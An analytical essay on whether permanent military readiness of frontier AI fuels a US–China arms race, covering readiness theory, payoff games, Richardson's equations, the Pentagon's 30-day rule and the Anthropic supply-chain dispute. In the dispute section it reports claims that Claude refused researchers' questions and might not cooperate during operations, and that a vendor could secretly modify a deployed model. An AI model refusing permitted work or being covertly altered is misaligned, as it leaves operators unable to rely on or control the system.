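# Does keeping frontier AI permanently ready for deployment drive an arms race?

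## What does it mean to keep frontier AI ready, and when is competition an arms race?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train these models and sell access to businesses, individuals and governments, including armed forces and intelligence agencies. In the United States, it has become common to say that the country is in an AI race with China (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

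Before a government can use a new model, somebody has to approve it, find computers to run it on, connect it to the right data and teach people to work with it, which can take a long time. States and companies that care about speed try to keep the newest model hosted, authorised, integrated and updated at all times, with staff trained to use it, so that they can start using it almost as soon as they decide to. This is continuous deployment readiness. The Pentagon's rule that new models should reach its users within 30 days of public release is a step towards it.

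If one state can use its best AI immediately, its rival may conclude that it needs the same ability. Two states that can both act immediately may be more likely to get into a war by mistake or to deploy a system that does not work. Whether this worry is justified depends a good deal on what "ready" and "arms race" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

### Ready now, or able to get ready

In *Military Readiness* (1995), the political scientist Richard Betts distinguished operational readiness, the ability to fight immediately, from structural readiness, the number of organised units that add to a country's power but need time to gear up in a crisis. He added mobilisation readiness, the plans that shorten the time needed to rebuild a large military from a small one.

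An army pays for forces that are ready now and forces that can be made ready later from the same budget. *'Just in Case' versus 'Just in Time'* (Galvin, 2023), a US Army War College teaching paper, gives the example of an army that has fifteen brigades and needs ten for its war plans. It can keep ten fully ready and leave the other five at a lower level of readiness, or it can modernise the five and accept ten that are 80% ready and need 30 days to deploy. Galvin says the choice depends on how likely the army is to fight soon. Full readiness uses fuel and spare parts every day, and the exercises that produce it wear out the equipment.

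Admiral John Harvey, a former head of the US Navy's Fleet Forces Command, restated Betts's test in War on the Rocks' *Get Real on Military Readiness*. A country is ready if the time it needs to turn potential capability into the capability it requires is no longer than the time between the decision to convert and the start of the conflict. In symbols:

conversion time ≤ time available

This defines readiness by both time and task. The Pentagon's own definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, is the ability of forces "to fight and meet the demands of assigned missions", which doesn't mention time. For AI, timing is the interesting part, so readiness here means how soon a capability can be used at the intended scale after a decision to use it.

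Readiness also depends on the task. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Military Readiness*, the US Army strategist Daniel Sukman recalls Task Force Smith, an American unit that was ready to deploy from Japan to Korea during the Korean War but not ready to fight. Similarly, a model that summarises documents well may not be ready to run a cyber operation.

### The chain and its missing link

Frontier AI is ready only when at least seven things are in place. The list adapts military practice by analogy and is not a published standard. The last column uses an invented example in which a defence ministry decides, in a crisis, that 2,000 analysts should be using a frontier model on secret satellite images within 30 days.

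| Link | What has to be in place | Days still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | A finished model that the ministry has the right to run | 0 |
| Testing | Results for this task, beyond general test scores | 0 |
| Authorisation | Legal approval for the use, security approval for the network | 0 |
| Computing capacity | Enough AI chips on the network that holds the images | 150 |
| Connections | Access to the images and to the analysts' software | 10 |
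| Users | Analysts who know how to use the model and where it fails | 14 |
| Updates | A safe route for bringing in the next version | 5 |

The ministry has a contract, good test results and a signed approval, so it could truthfully tell a minister that the country "has" the model. But the secret network has no AI chips. The chips must work before the connections can, and the connections must work before the analysts can train, so the delays add up to 150 + 10 + 14 = 174 days, or nearly six months. Building the update route adds no time because it can happen in parallel. If the chips had already been there, the total would have been 24 days and the ministry would have met its deadline.

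Nor does effort elsewhere help much. If the ministry halves its training time, 174 days becomes 167.

In armies, one weak component can limit overall readiness. The US Army scores a unit on its personnel, their training, its equipment on hand and the condition of that equipment. Galvin explains that the overall rating is usually the lowest of these four scores, not their average. Sukman, following Betts, points out that an armoured brigade at the highest level of training is a waste of money if no ships or aircraft can move it within 90 days. *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Harrison, 2026) finds the same pattern in whole countries. In 1917 the United States drafted men much faster than it could arm them, and its own industry made only about 10% of the artillery and tanks that American forces used in the First World War.

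Even with every part in place, a system may not work as a whole. Sukman describes a brigade whose platoons and companies have each trained at their own level but have never trained together as a brigade. A ministry that has checked its model, network and analysts separately is in much the same position.

### Four postures

States and companies differ in how much of the chain they keep complete.

An actor has a latent capability when it could build or field an AI system but has not yet made it usable. For example, it may have engineers, chips and an older model but need a year to get the new system working. Latent capability is the AI counterpart of what Harrison calls mobilisation readiness, a country's ability to turn its resources into military power at speed and scale.

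Other actors have a finished model that they use only internally, and outsiders may not know it exists. The deployment lag is the time between a model existing inside its developer and its being deployed and visible to rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this lag in a formal model of competing AI firms. In that formal model, a longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to develop slowly. The formal model also assumes that an internal capability produces profit and risk only after the lag ends. This seems too simple, because Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, so a developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

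A model held in reserve has completed all or nearly all the steps needed for deployment, but nobody uses it in ordinary times. The ministry has installed it on the secret network, cleared it and left it switched off. In theory it could be in use within hours, but it becomes less ready over time because staff move on, data formats change and the approved version becomes outdated.

Continuous deployment readiness, in the full sense, means keeping a model permanently in use, with thousands of people working with it every day and replacing it when a better version arrives. Daily use keeps staff in practice and exposes faults early, but it also makes the organisation depend on the model and gives rivals more to notice.

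In Betts's terms, the model in permanent use is operationally ready, and so is the reserve if someone maintains it. Latent capability belongs with the forces that need time to become ready. The developer's internal model is hard to classify because the developer can use it immediately, while the defence ministry might need six months.

### How software differs from tanks

A second tank costs about as much as the first, whereas a second copy of a model requires only the computing power to run it. Betts's choice between a large force that deploys slowly and a small one that deploys quickly therefore applies less strongly to AI. Once the chain works for a hundred users, the main obstacle to serving ten thousand is getting enough chips. Software also does not wear out with use, but chips held in reserve for a crisis are not available to train the next model.

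Versions also age within months. A model frozen in January works just as well in December, but by then rivals may have something much better. Armies face a slower version of this problem, and Betts wrote about the expense of keeping advanced systems long after their efficiency has begun to decline. AI models are superseded so quickly that the means of updating them matters as much as the models themselves. Somebody also has to test and authorise each new version, so a state has to keep renewing its AI readiness.

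Rivals see little of this. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and existing measures of what a model can do are imprecise. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the difficulty of verification recurs in most of the proposals for treaties and institutions. Several of those works focus on chips instead, since hardware is at least tangible. A rival can probably learn that a data centre exists and that a ministry has signed a contract. It will struggle far more to learn which version runs there, what data it can access and whether the staff can use it, so any response to a state's readiness will rest largely on guesswork.

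### What counts as an arms race

An arms race is an abnormally fast military build-up in which rivals respond to each other. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, takes his definition in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who required abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more roughly comparable states at the same time, driven by their rivalry and not by domestic causes. Wallace took real growth of 4 to 5% a year as the historical norm and put arms races above 10%, sometimes as high as 20 or 25%. Over five years, a budget of 100 becomes about 125 at 4.5% growth, 161 at 10% and 249 at 20%. Scharre applied this test to military AI in 2021 and concluded that spending was far too low to count as an arms race.

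Most writers on the subject are similarly cautious about the label. Hatz reports that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, though they accept that military applications could produce an arms race within it. An article in Lawfare objects to the word "race" because it makes readers imagine a finish line.

Spending is also a poor measure of readiness. A ministry can cut its deployment delay from a year to a month by rewriting its approval rules, with almost no change to its budget. It would make more sense to measure how fast each side's delay is shrinking, and to ask whether it is shrinking because of what the other side does. Two states that both hurry because the same commercial product has just come out are modernising in parallel rather than racing each other.

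A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* popularized the phrase. Suppose a state connects a frontier model to its networks to find intruders faster. If its neighbour notices, it sees a system that could also find ways into other people's networks. Both may end up worse off even though neither wants a fight. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, calls this the rational foundation of the "spiral model", in which states that seek only security still drift into competition. He also asks why making a rival less secure should be bad in itself, since it might deter the rival. The harm comes from how the rival responds. An arms race is one possible response, but a security dilemma can exist for years without one.

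### The prisoner's dilemma

Jervis analysed the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither acted selfishly. In this version, states A and B each choose whether to hold back or to keep frontier AI permanently ready. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and A's result comes first.

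| | B holds back | B keeps AI ready |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A keeps AI ready** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by being ready and 3 by holding back. If B is ready, A gets 2 by being ready and 1 by holding back. So A chooses readiness either way, and so does B. They each get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had held back. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Both holding back is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by being ready.

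Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely when exploiting the other side gains little and being exploited does little harm, when both sides do well under mutual restraint and badly under mutual competition, and when each expects the other to cooperate. For example, if the reward in the table for being the only one ready fell from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because the lead would be short, A would prefer to hold back if B did (3 against 2.5) and to be ready if B was (2 against 1). Both sides holding back and both being ready would then be equilibria, and A's choice would depend on whether it trusted B to hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do so is at least two in three.

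Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes such arms-race dynamics as relatively common between states. An observer who sees two states both keeping their AI ready cannot tell whether they are in a trust dilemma or a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance could end the competition in the first case but would achieve nothing in the second.

Each table also falls short of describing an arms race because it covers only one choice. Two states could both become ready, get their 2 points and stop there. In a race, they would have a reason to keep going. The ageing of AI models may give them one, since both states face the same choice again with each new version.

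### Three claims

The argument that permanent readiness drives a dangerous arms race is really three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that readiness causes matching, which means raising one's own capability or readiness because a rival has raised its own. Supporting this claim requires evidence that the rival moved after the first side did, and some sign that it would not have done so anyway. Showing only that both sides became readier is not enough.

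Matching may not become a self-sustaining race. A rival might match once and be content, or respond a little less each time until the matching stops.

The remaining claim is that the race makes conflict or accidents more likely. Scholars disagree about whether arms races lead to war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which looks at how smaller wars spread military AI, expects arms-race dynamics to intensify but judges the resulting rise in the chance of a great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". Rushed development can cause accidents even without a rival. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, and the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. The effect later caused a crash that killed 19 American service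 members.

If each of the three claims has a 60% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it hold, the whole argument has about a 22% chance. Little research measures any of the three directly for AI readiness, and most of the relevant evidence comes from formal models, experiments and the history of other weapons.

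## How ready do the United States and China keep frontier AI for military use?

The Pentagon has ordered its staff to keep the newest AI models in use at all times. It has largely done so for everyday office work and has used one frontier model heavily in a war, but it seems far from doing so for most classified work. China's leaders have published their aims, but outsiders know little about what AI Chinese forces use. The evidence is direct, consisting of orders, contracts and reported deployments, though much of the American evidence comes from officials describing their own programmes.

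### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new name for the Secretary of Defense), signed an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026). He told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with AI companies to get their latest models to users within 30 days of public release. He also made meeting this deadline "a primary procurement criterion" for future models, so a company that delivers slowly may lose a contract to a faster one with a weaker product.

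The deadline runs from a model's public release, so the rule doesn't cover unreleased models. Hegseth also didn't define "deployed". He wrote that the department must sustain rapid updates "across all echelons", but an office could claim to have met the deadline once a few hundred people had access, which would fall short of the intended scale.

The memorandum also puts pressure on people who might slow deployment. Hegseth set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including a programme for drone swarms, one for AI agents that help plan and run battles, and GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial models. Each project's leader must report monthly to the Deputy Secretary, with measures of how fast the project deploys new systems and completes its operational cycles. The first demonstrations were due within six months, by about 9 July.

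A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing, certification and security approvals among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting and hiring rules. An official who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official.

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its operators intend. He gave no estimate of either risk, and the memorandum doesn't distinguish between uses of AI, though one ranking is unlikely to hold for all of them. A poor summary of the leave policy only wastes someone's time, but people may die if a model misidentifies a building as a missile store, so a month's delay in deploying it for targeting might well be justified.

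### GenAI.mil

The department had launched GenAI.mil a month earlier, on 9 December 2025, with a government version of Google's Gemini as its first model. According to the Department of War's announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the tools were approved for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The department also offered free training to all its employees.

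The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 users at its December launch to 1.5 million in mid-June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By early July it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and on 24 September Graham reported that more than 2 million people had used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These figures aren't directly comparable, because Constantin's 1.5 million are daily users, Graham's 2 million are weekly users, and Kelley's headline figure has no period attached. Still, the department has about three million civilian and military personnel, so roughly two in three of them may now use the platform in a given week.

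This is the clearest known case of a military keeping frontier AI permanently in use. The models are hosted and approved, and a very large number of people have practice using them. The department could probably have another 100,000 staff using them to summarise unclassified reports tomorrow.

The benefit is harder to establish. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that an AI agent his team built with the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* also reports his claim that another tool cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These savings are large if they hold up, but they are one official's examples of his own team's work, and they come from tasks that somebody can check afterwards.

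GenAI.mil looks less impressive when judged by the 30-day rule. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 1 September that the platform was expanding beyond Gemini. That was almost nine months after the launch and 235 days after Hegseth's memorandum, although ChatGPT and Grok had been on public sale for years. Adding a new supplier takes longer than updating an existing one, so the delay doesn't prove that the department breaks its rule with each new version of Gemini, but it does suggest that 30 days is realistic only for existing suppliers.

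### Claude in the Iran campaign

Secret networks matter more for war. The department began using Claude, a model family from the American company Anthropic, in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Officers used it through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps them choose targets.

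In 2026 US Central Command used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the number of targets generated and ranked in the first 24 hours at roughly 1,000. Over 38 days American forces carried out 13,000 strikes, about 340 a day. Project Maven has since claimed a rate of 5,000 targets a day.

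For this one use, the network, the data and the trained staff were all in place on the first day of the campaign. But the January memorandum contributed little to that readiness, because the department had already spent two years building Claude into its operations, starting in 2024. It's unclear how much an order to deploy the next model in 30 days would have added.

The campaign also shows that a force can be ready to use a system without knowing how well it works. The newest public test results for Maven date from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts in the same evaluations. Maven may have improved a great deal since, and object recognition is probably a different component from the language model. Kane and Chaudhry complain that nobody can say how many of its identifications in the Iran campaign were right. Target counts measure speed,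 as do most of the measures Hegseth asked for.

On 1 May the department raised the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, which makes it less dependent on any single company. But clearance is only one step toward deployment, and Kane and Chaudhry say that the department has not expanded its evaluation staff, computing infrastructure or legal capacity to match.

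### Why 30 days is so difficult

The department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the Pace-Setting Projects and, as of mid-August, had not commented on their status. The projects may be late, or they may have succeeded in secret, but the department has been keen to advertise its speed and would presumably have announced a success.

Waiving rules can't remove every delay. Kane and Chaudhry list how long several steps take in practice:

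| Step | Reported time | Repeated for each new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance for an engineer | Most of a year | No |
| Accreditation of a Pentagon-owned computing facility | 6 to 18 months, or over 2 years if classified or complex | No |
| Authority to operate on a government network | 12 to 18 months | Often, because reviewers assess a fixed version |
| Evaluation of the model on its military task | No established standard | Yes |

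The steps that happen only once delay the first deployment, but a department that has completed them can still update its models quickly. The authority to operate, which certifies that a system is secure enough for the network, is more of a problem because reviewers tie it to a particular version. If a company releases a better model every three months and the review takes twelve, the company will have released four newer models by the time the department approves the first. If the department then starts the process again with the newest model each time, every model it approves will already be a year old.

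Hegseth therefore had a reasonable complaint about the old system. Congress partly agrees, and has written into law both continuous authorisation and reciprocity, under which one service accepts another's approval. In practice, a second service often repeats the whole review. None of the department decision-makers surveyed in mid-2026 reported an authorisation that took less than six months.

The objection to the 30-day rule is mostly about evaluation, which tests whether a model does its job and how it fails when it doesn't. This is different from a security review, which checks whether the model endangers the network. Kane and Chaudhry want the department to speed up the security review by giving provisional approvals, and to keep the evaluation as a separate check that nobody can rush. Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but their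 proposal would get new models onto networks sooner.

Other specialists share the concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop in *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the timescales she saw in four earlier contracts for frontier models. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls the lack of proper evaluation the core problem in the department's rapid adoption of AI. Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, says that both the memorandum and the latest defence authorisation act set timelines without fixing long-standing gaps in how the services buy technology.

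In the memorandum, Hegseth's answer is to put models into operators' hands, collect feedback within days and push out updates. Software companies work this way, and for many tasks it is probably better than a long test, because an analyst who gets a bad summary will notice and complain. It works much less well for errors users can't see. In 2003 American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust them. Kane and Chaudhry point out that, unlike a language model released last month, the Patriot had been through decades of testing and had one narrow job.

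The department has also been losing the people who would do the testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its operational test office by about half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The team responsible for AI assurance lost staff in 2026 while it was drawing up clearer procedures. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for AI. All three deadlines had passed by August 2026, but the department had set up none of them.

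Access to data may be improving. In October Andrew Mapes, the deputy head of the Chief Digital and AI Office, said there was an expectation "from the top" that every part of the department will share its data. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* reports that the office's work covers 800 data sources and about three million users. Two months earlier, Kane and Chaudhry had written that the department still had no unified way to give frontier models access to operational data. Both accounts could be true, because a model may be unable to use a source that officials can find in a catalogue if the model is on a different network.

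### The rule in late 2026

The 30-day rule appears to remain in force. President Trump signed the newest relevant directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. He ordered national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their procurement so that they can rapidly take on new models from several vendors. Kane and Chaudhry read the memorandum as requiring deployment within a month, but its public text gives no number of days for deployment, and the 30-day figure comes only from Hegseth.

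Trump paired this with several orders that might make the deadline more achievable, including a plan for secure computing facilities, an AI test range, standard testing methods and a training curriculum. These orders make the memorandum more balanced than Hegseth's, and it also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable. However, it does not make any one office responsible for checking that the AI meets this standard. The facilities and the test range depend on money from Congress, and agencies can act on the order to adopt models long before the test range exists.

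### How the Pentagon lost access to Claude

The department lost Claude over the terms of a contract, not because of a technical fault or a shortage of chips.

Anthropic had agreed to national security work but prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January memorandum required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept this term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude it from its own systems and its contractors' work. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. This chronology comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses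 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the later court opinion.

The Department of War barred other contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying it to the department for up to 180 days, which suggests that the model was hard to replace. In court, Anthropic called the two measures contradictory (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A more charitable reading is that the department wanted to stop using Claude but could not do so safely in the middle of a war. Either way, the more deeply a military builds a model into its daily work, the longer it needs to remove it.

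Each side can blame the other for the lost readiness. The department argues that a commander can't rely on a tool whose maker may object during an operation. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would breach its terms of use. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that officials feared loss of life if the model failed to cooperate during active operations. If they were right, Claude was never fully ready, because its use depended partly on a private company's consent.

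However, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The Iran campaign also suggests that the restrictions left plenty of room for military use. The department gave up a system that worked for most purposes because it could not use it for all of them. It may have thought this worthwhile as a lesson to other suppliers, but the decision made it less ready in the short run.

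Trump's June memorandum extended the same approach to every supplier. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that American forces depend on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes including threat intelligence and mission-critical work.

Exceptions seem to matter in practice. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency within the department, has reportedly kept using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities, despite the designation. In October, 17 former senior officials, including a former Director of National Intelligence, cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as a sign of the harm that excluding the company could do, in a court filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security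 Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If the NSA does still use the model, the department lost readiness only where it could find a substitute. That would be sensible, but it fits poorly with the claim that Anthropic's products are too risky to use.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts' rulings conflict. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled against the department under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law that covers risks from "any person". The judges disagreed about whether this law requires malicious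 intent, and the majority held that it does not.

The department needs only one valid designation to exclude Claude from its own supply chain. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the California injunction still blocks the broader measures, and that contractors need to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. It also says the department has until 30 September to end all its Anthropic-related activities.

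On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Even if Anthropic wins, the department may not go back to using Claude, because it would be free to buy from the seven or more other companies it has now cleared.

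### What is known about China

China's government has publicly stated its general aim. Its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In his report to the 2022 Communist Party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Neither document sets a deadline for fielding new models, and no Chinese equivalent of the 30-day rule is publicly known.

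The best public evidence comes from purchasing notices, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes some of its unclassified ones. A tender shows that a unit wants a system and an award shows that it has chosen a supplier, but neither shows that the system arrived, worked or is being used. The notices are therefore evidence only that someone has started work on a link in the readiness chain.

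In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used these notices to study 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but many younger private firms and universities also won contracts, so the PLA can draw on a broad range of suppliers. However, the contracts cover all kinds of AI, and the data end in December 2024, a month before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous.

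The evidence for what happened next is thinner. Reuters, in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (October 2025), found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's model family. A few months earlier, an American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and its associated defence industry. The official's count covered a wider set of organisations, which must explain part of the gap. But the counts differ by a factor of more than ten, so neither is much of a guide to how many Chinese units use DeepSeek.

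Claims about finished systems come mostly from the people who built them. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. A system can easily be that fast if its assessments are poor. Neither a trade display nor a university's own test shows that an army unit uses the system every day.

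In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, another CSET study, Bresnick (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on AI and warfare and found that Chinese specialists also worried about data, networks and testing, among other things. The articles predate the current generation of models. Some of the problems they describe resemble the Pentagon's, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that China secretly has a system that works smoothly.

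China may have an advantage in the link that failed in the Anthropic dispute. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a military unit can copy them onto a closed network and keep running the model without the company's cooperation. The unit still needs chips, and American export controls restrict China's supply of the best ones. There is almost no public evidence on the remaining links.

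American readiness may look greater than China's partly because it is much easier to see. The US public record includes weekly user numbers, the name of a model used in a particular war, missed deadlines and months of litigation. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so no recent campaign has shown its systems in use, and its courts do not publish disputes between the defence ministry and AI companies. In the June memorandum, Trump asserted that America's competitors already deploy AI for military and intelligence purposes, but he gave no examples. He also told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI.

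## Why would one side's readiness make its rival match it?

The United States and China could each be getting frontier AI ready for its own reasons. One is matching the other only if its rival's readiness changes what it does. Political scientists and economists have proposed several ways this could happen, mostly with battleships and missiles in mind. Nobody has tested these ideas on AI readiness, so the evidence here consists of models and analogies.

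### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the best known of them. Two states have arms levels x and y, which change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the speed at which one state adds arms. A state builds faster when its rival has more arms, and k and l measure how strongly it reacts. It builds more slowly when it already has a lot, because arms are expensive to keep. Richardson called this fatigue, and a and b measure it. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which here cover every reason to arm that would remain if the rival had no arms.

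The build-up settles at a stable level only if fatigue outweighs reaction, meaning that ab is greater than kl. Suppose two identical states have a = b = 1 and g = h = 1. If neither reacted to the other, each would stop at 1. If k = l = 0.8, each stops building when its arms equal 1 plus 0.8 times its rival's. Since both have the same level of arms, x, this means x = 1 + 0.8x, so each stops at 5. If k = l = 0.9, each stops at 10. If k = l = 1.1, each state always wants more arms than its rival has, so both keep building forever.

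Suppose both start with nothing and the time unit is a year:

| Reaction (k = l) | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 17.2 | 63.9 | None |

The three cases look much alike after two years, too early to see whether the yearly additions are shrinking or growing. By year 20, the states with a reaction of 0.8 are adding almost nothing, while those at 1.1 are adding more than 7 a year. GenAI.mil only launched in December 2025, so even perfect data on it would cover the early period, when a runaway race is hardest to recognise.

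Because the condition multiplies the two reactions, a calm state can offset a nervous one. If the nervous state's k is 1.5 and the calm state's l is 0.5, the product is 0.75 and the race settles, with the nervous state at 10 and the calm one at 6. But Smith notes that adding a third state can upset a stable pair. If every state reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6, any two of them alone settle at 2.5 each, but three never settle.

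### What readiness could change in the model

Let x be the amount of AI a state could use immediately. Readiness might increase k, because a rival that can act today is more worrying than one that needs a year to prepare. It might also reduce a, because copying software costs little and software doesn't wear out.

Two modest changes would quadruple the final level for the pair that settles at 5. If the reaction rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and fatigue fell from 1 to 0.95, the pair would settle at 1 ÷ (0.95 − 0.9) = 20. If fatigue fell further, to 0.9, the race would never settle. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

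Permanent readiness could also restrain an arms race, because constant testing and authorisation of new versions may make AI more expensive to keep ready than stored weapons. With a reaction of 0.8 and fatigue of 1.2, the final level is only 2.5, though nobody has measured either number for AI.

Readiness also has a limit, unlike the size of a battleship fleet. Once a state can use its AI immediately, it can't shorten the delay any further. Two states that match each other's speed will soon reach that limit, and they can then keep racing only over something else, such as the number of users, the supply of chips or the quality of the models.

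The main weakness of Richardson's model is that its states react without reasoning. Richardson himself wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The states never consider that their own buildup might alarm the rival, and they never negotiate.

The historical evidence is also mixed. Before the First World War, Britain aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, a policy close to a Richardson equation. Richardson took the exponential growth in European military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support for his theory. But Smith reports that most surveys of later research find little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases. Their spending seemed to follow the model from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

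### When the same model attacks and defends

Jervis explained why governments that do stop to think might still match each other. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* he argued that the dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence, and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Combining the two gives four situations:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
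|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Any build-up threatens the rival, so the pressure to match is strongest | A build-up threatens the rival a little, and a smaller response is enough |
| **Preparations look different** | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but may find defence too expensive | Peaceful states have little reason to worry |

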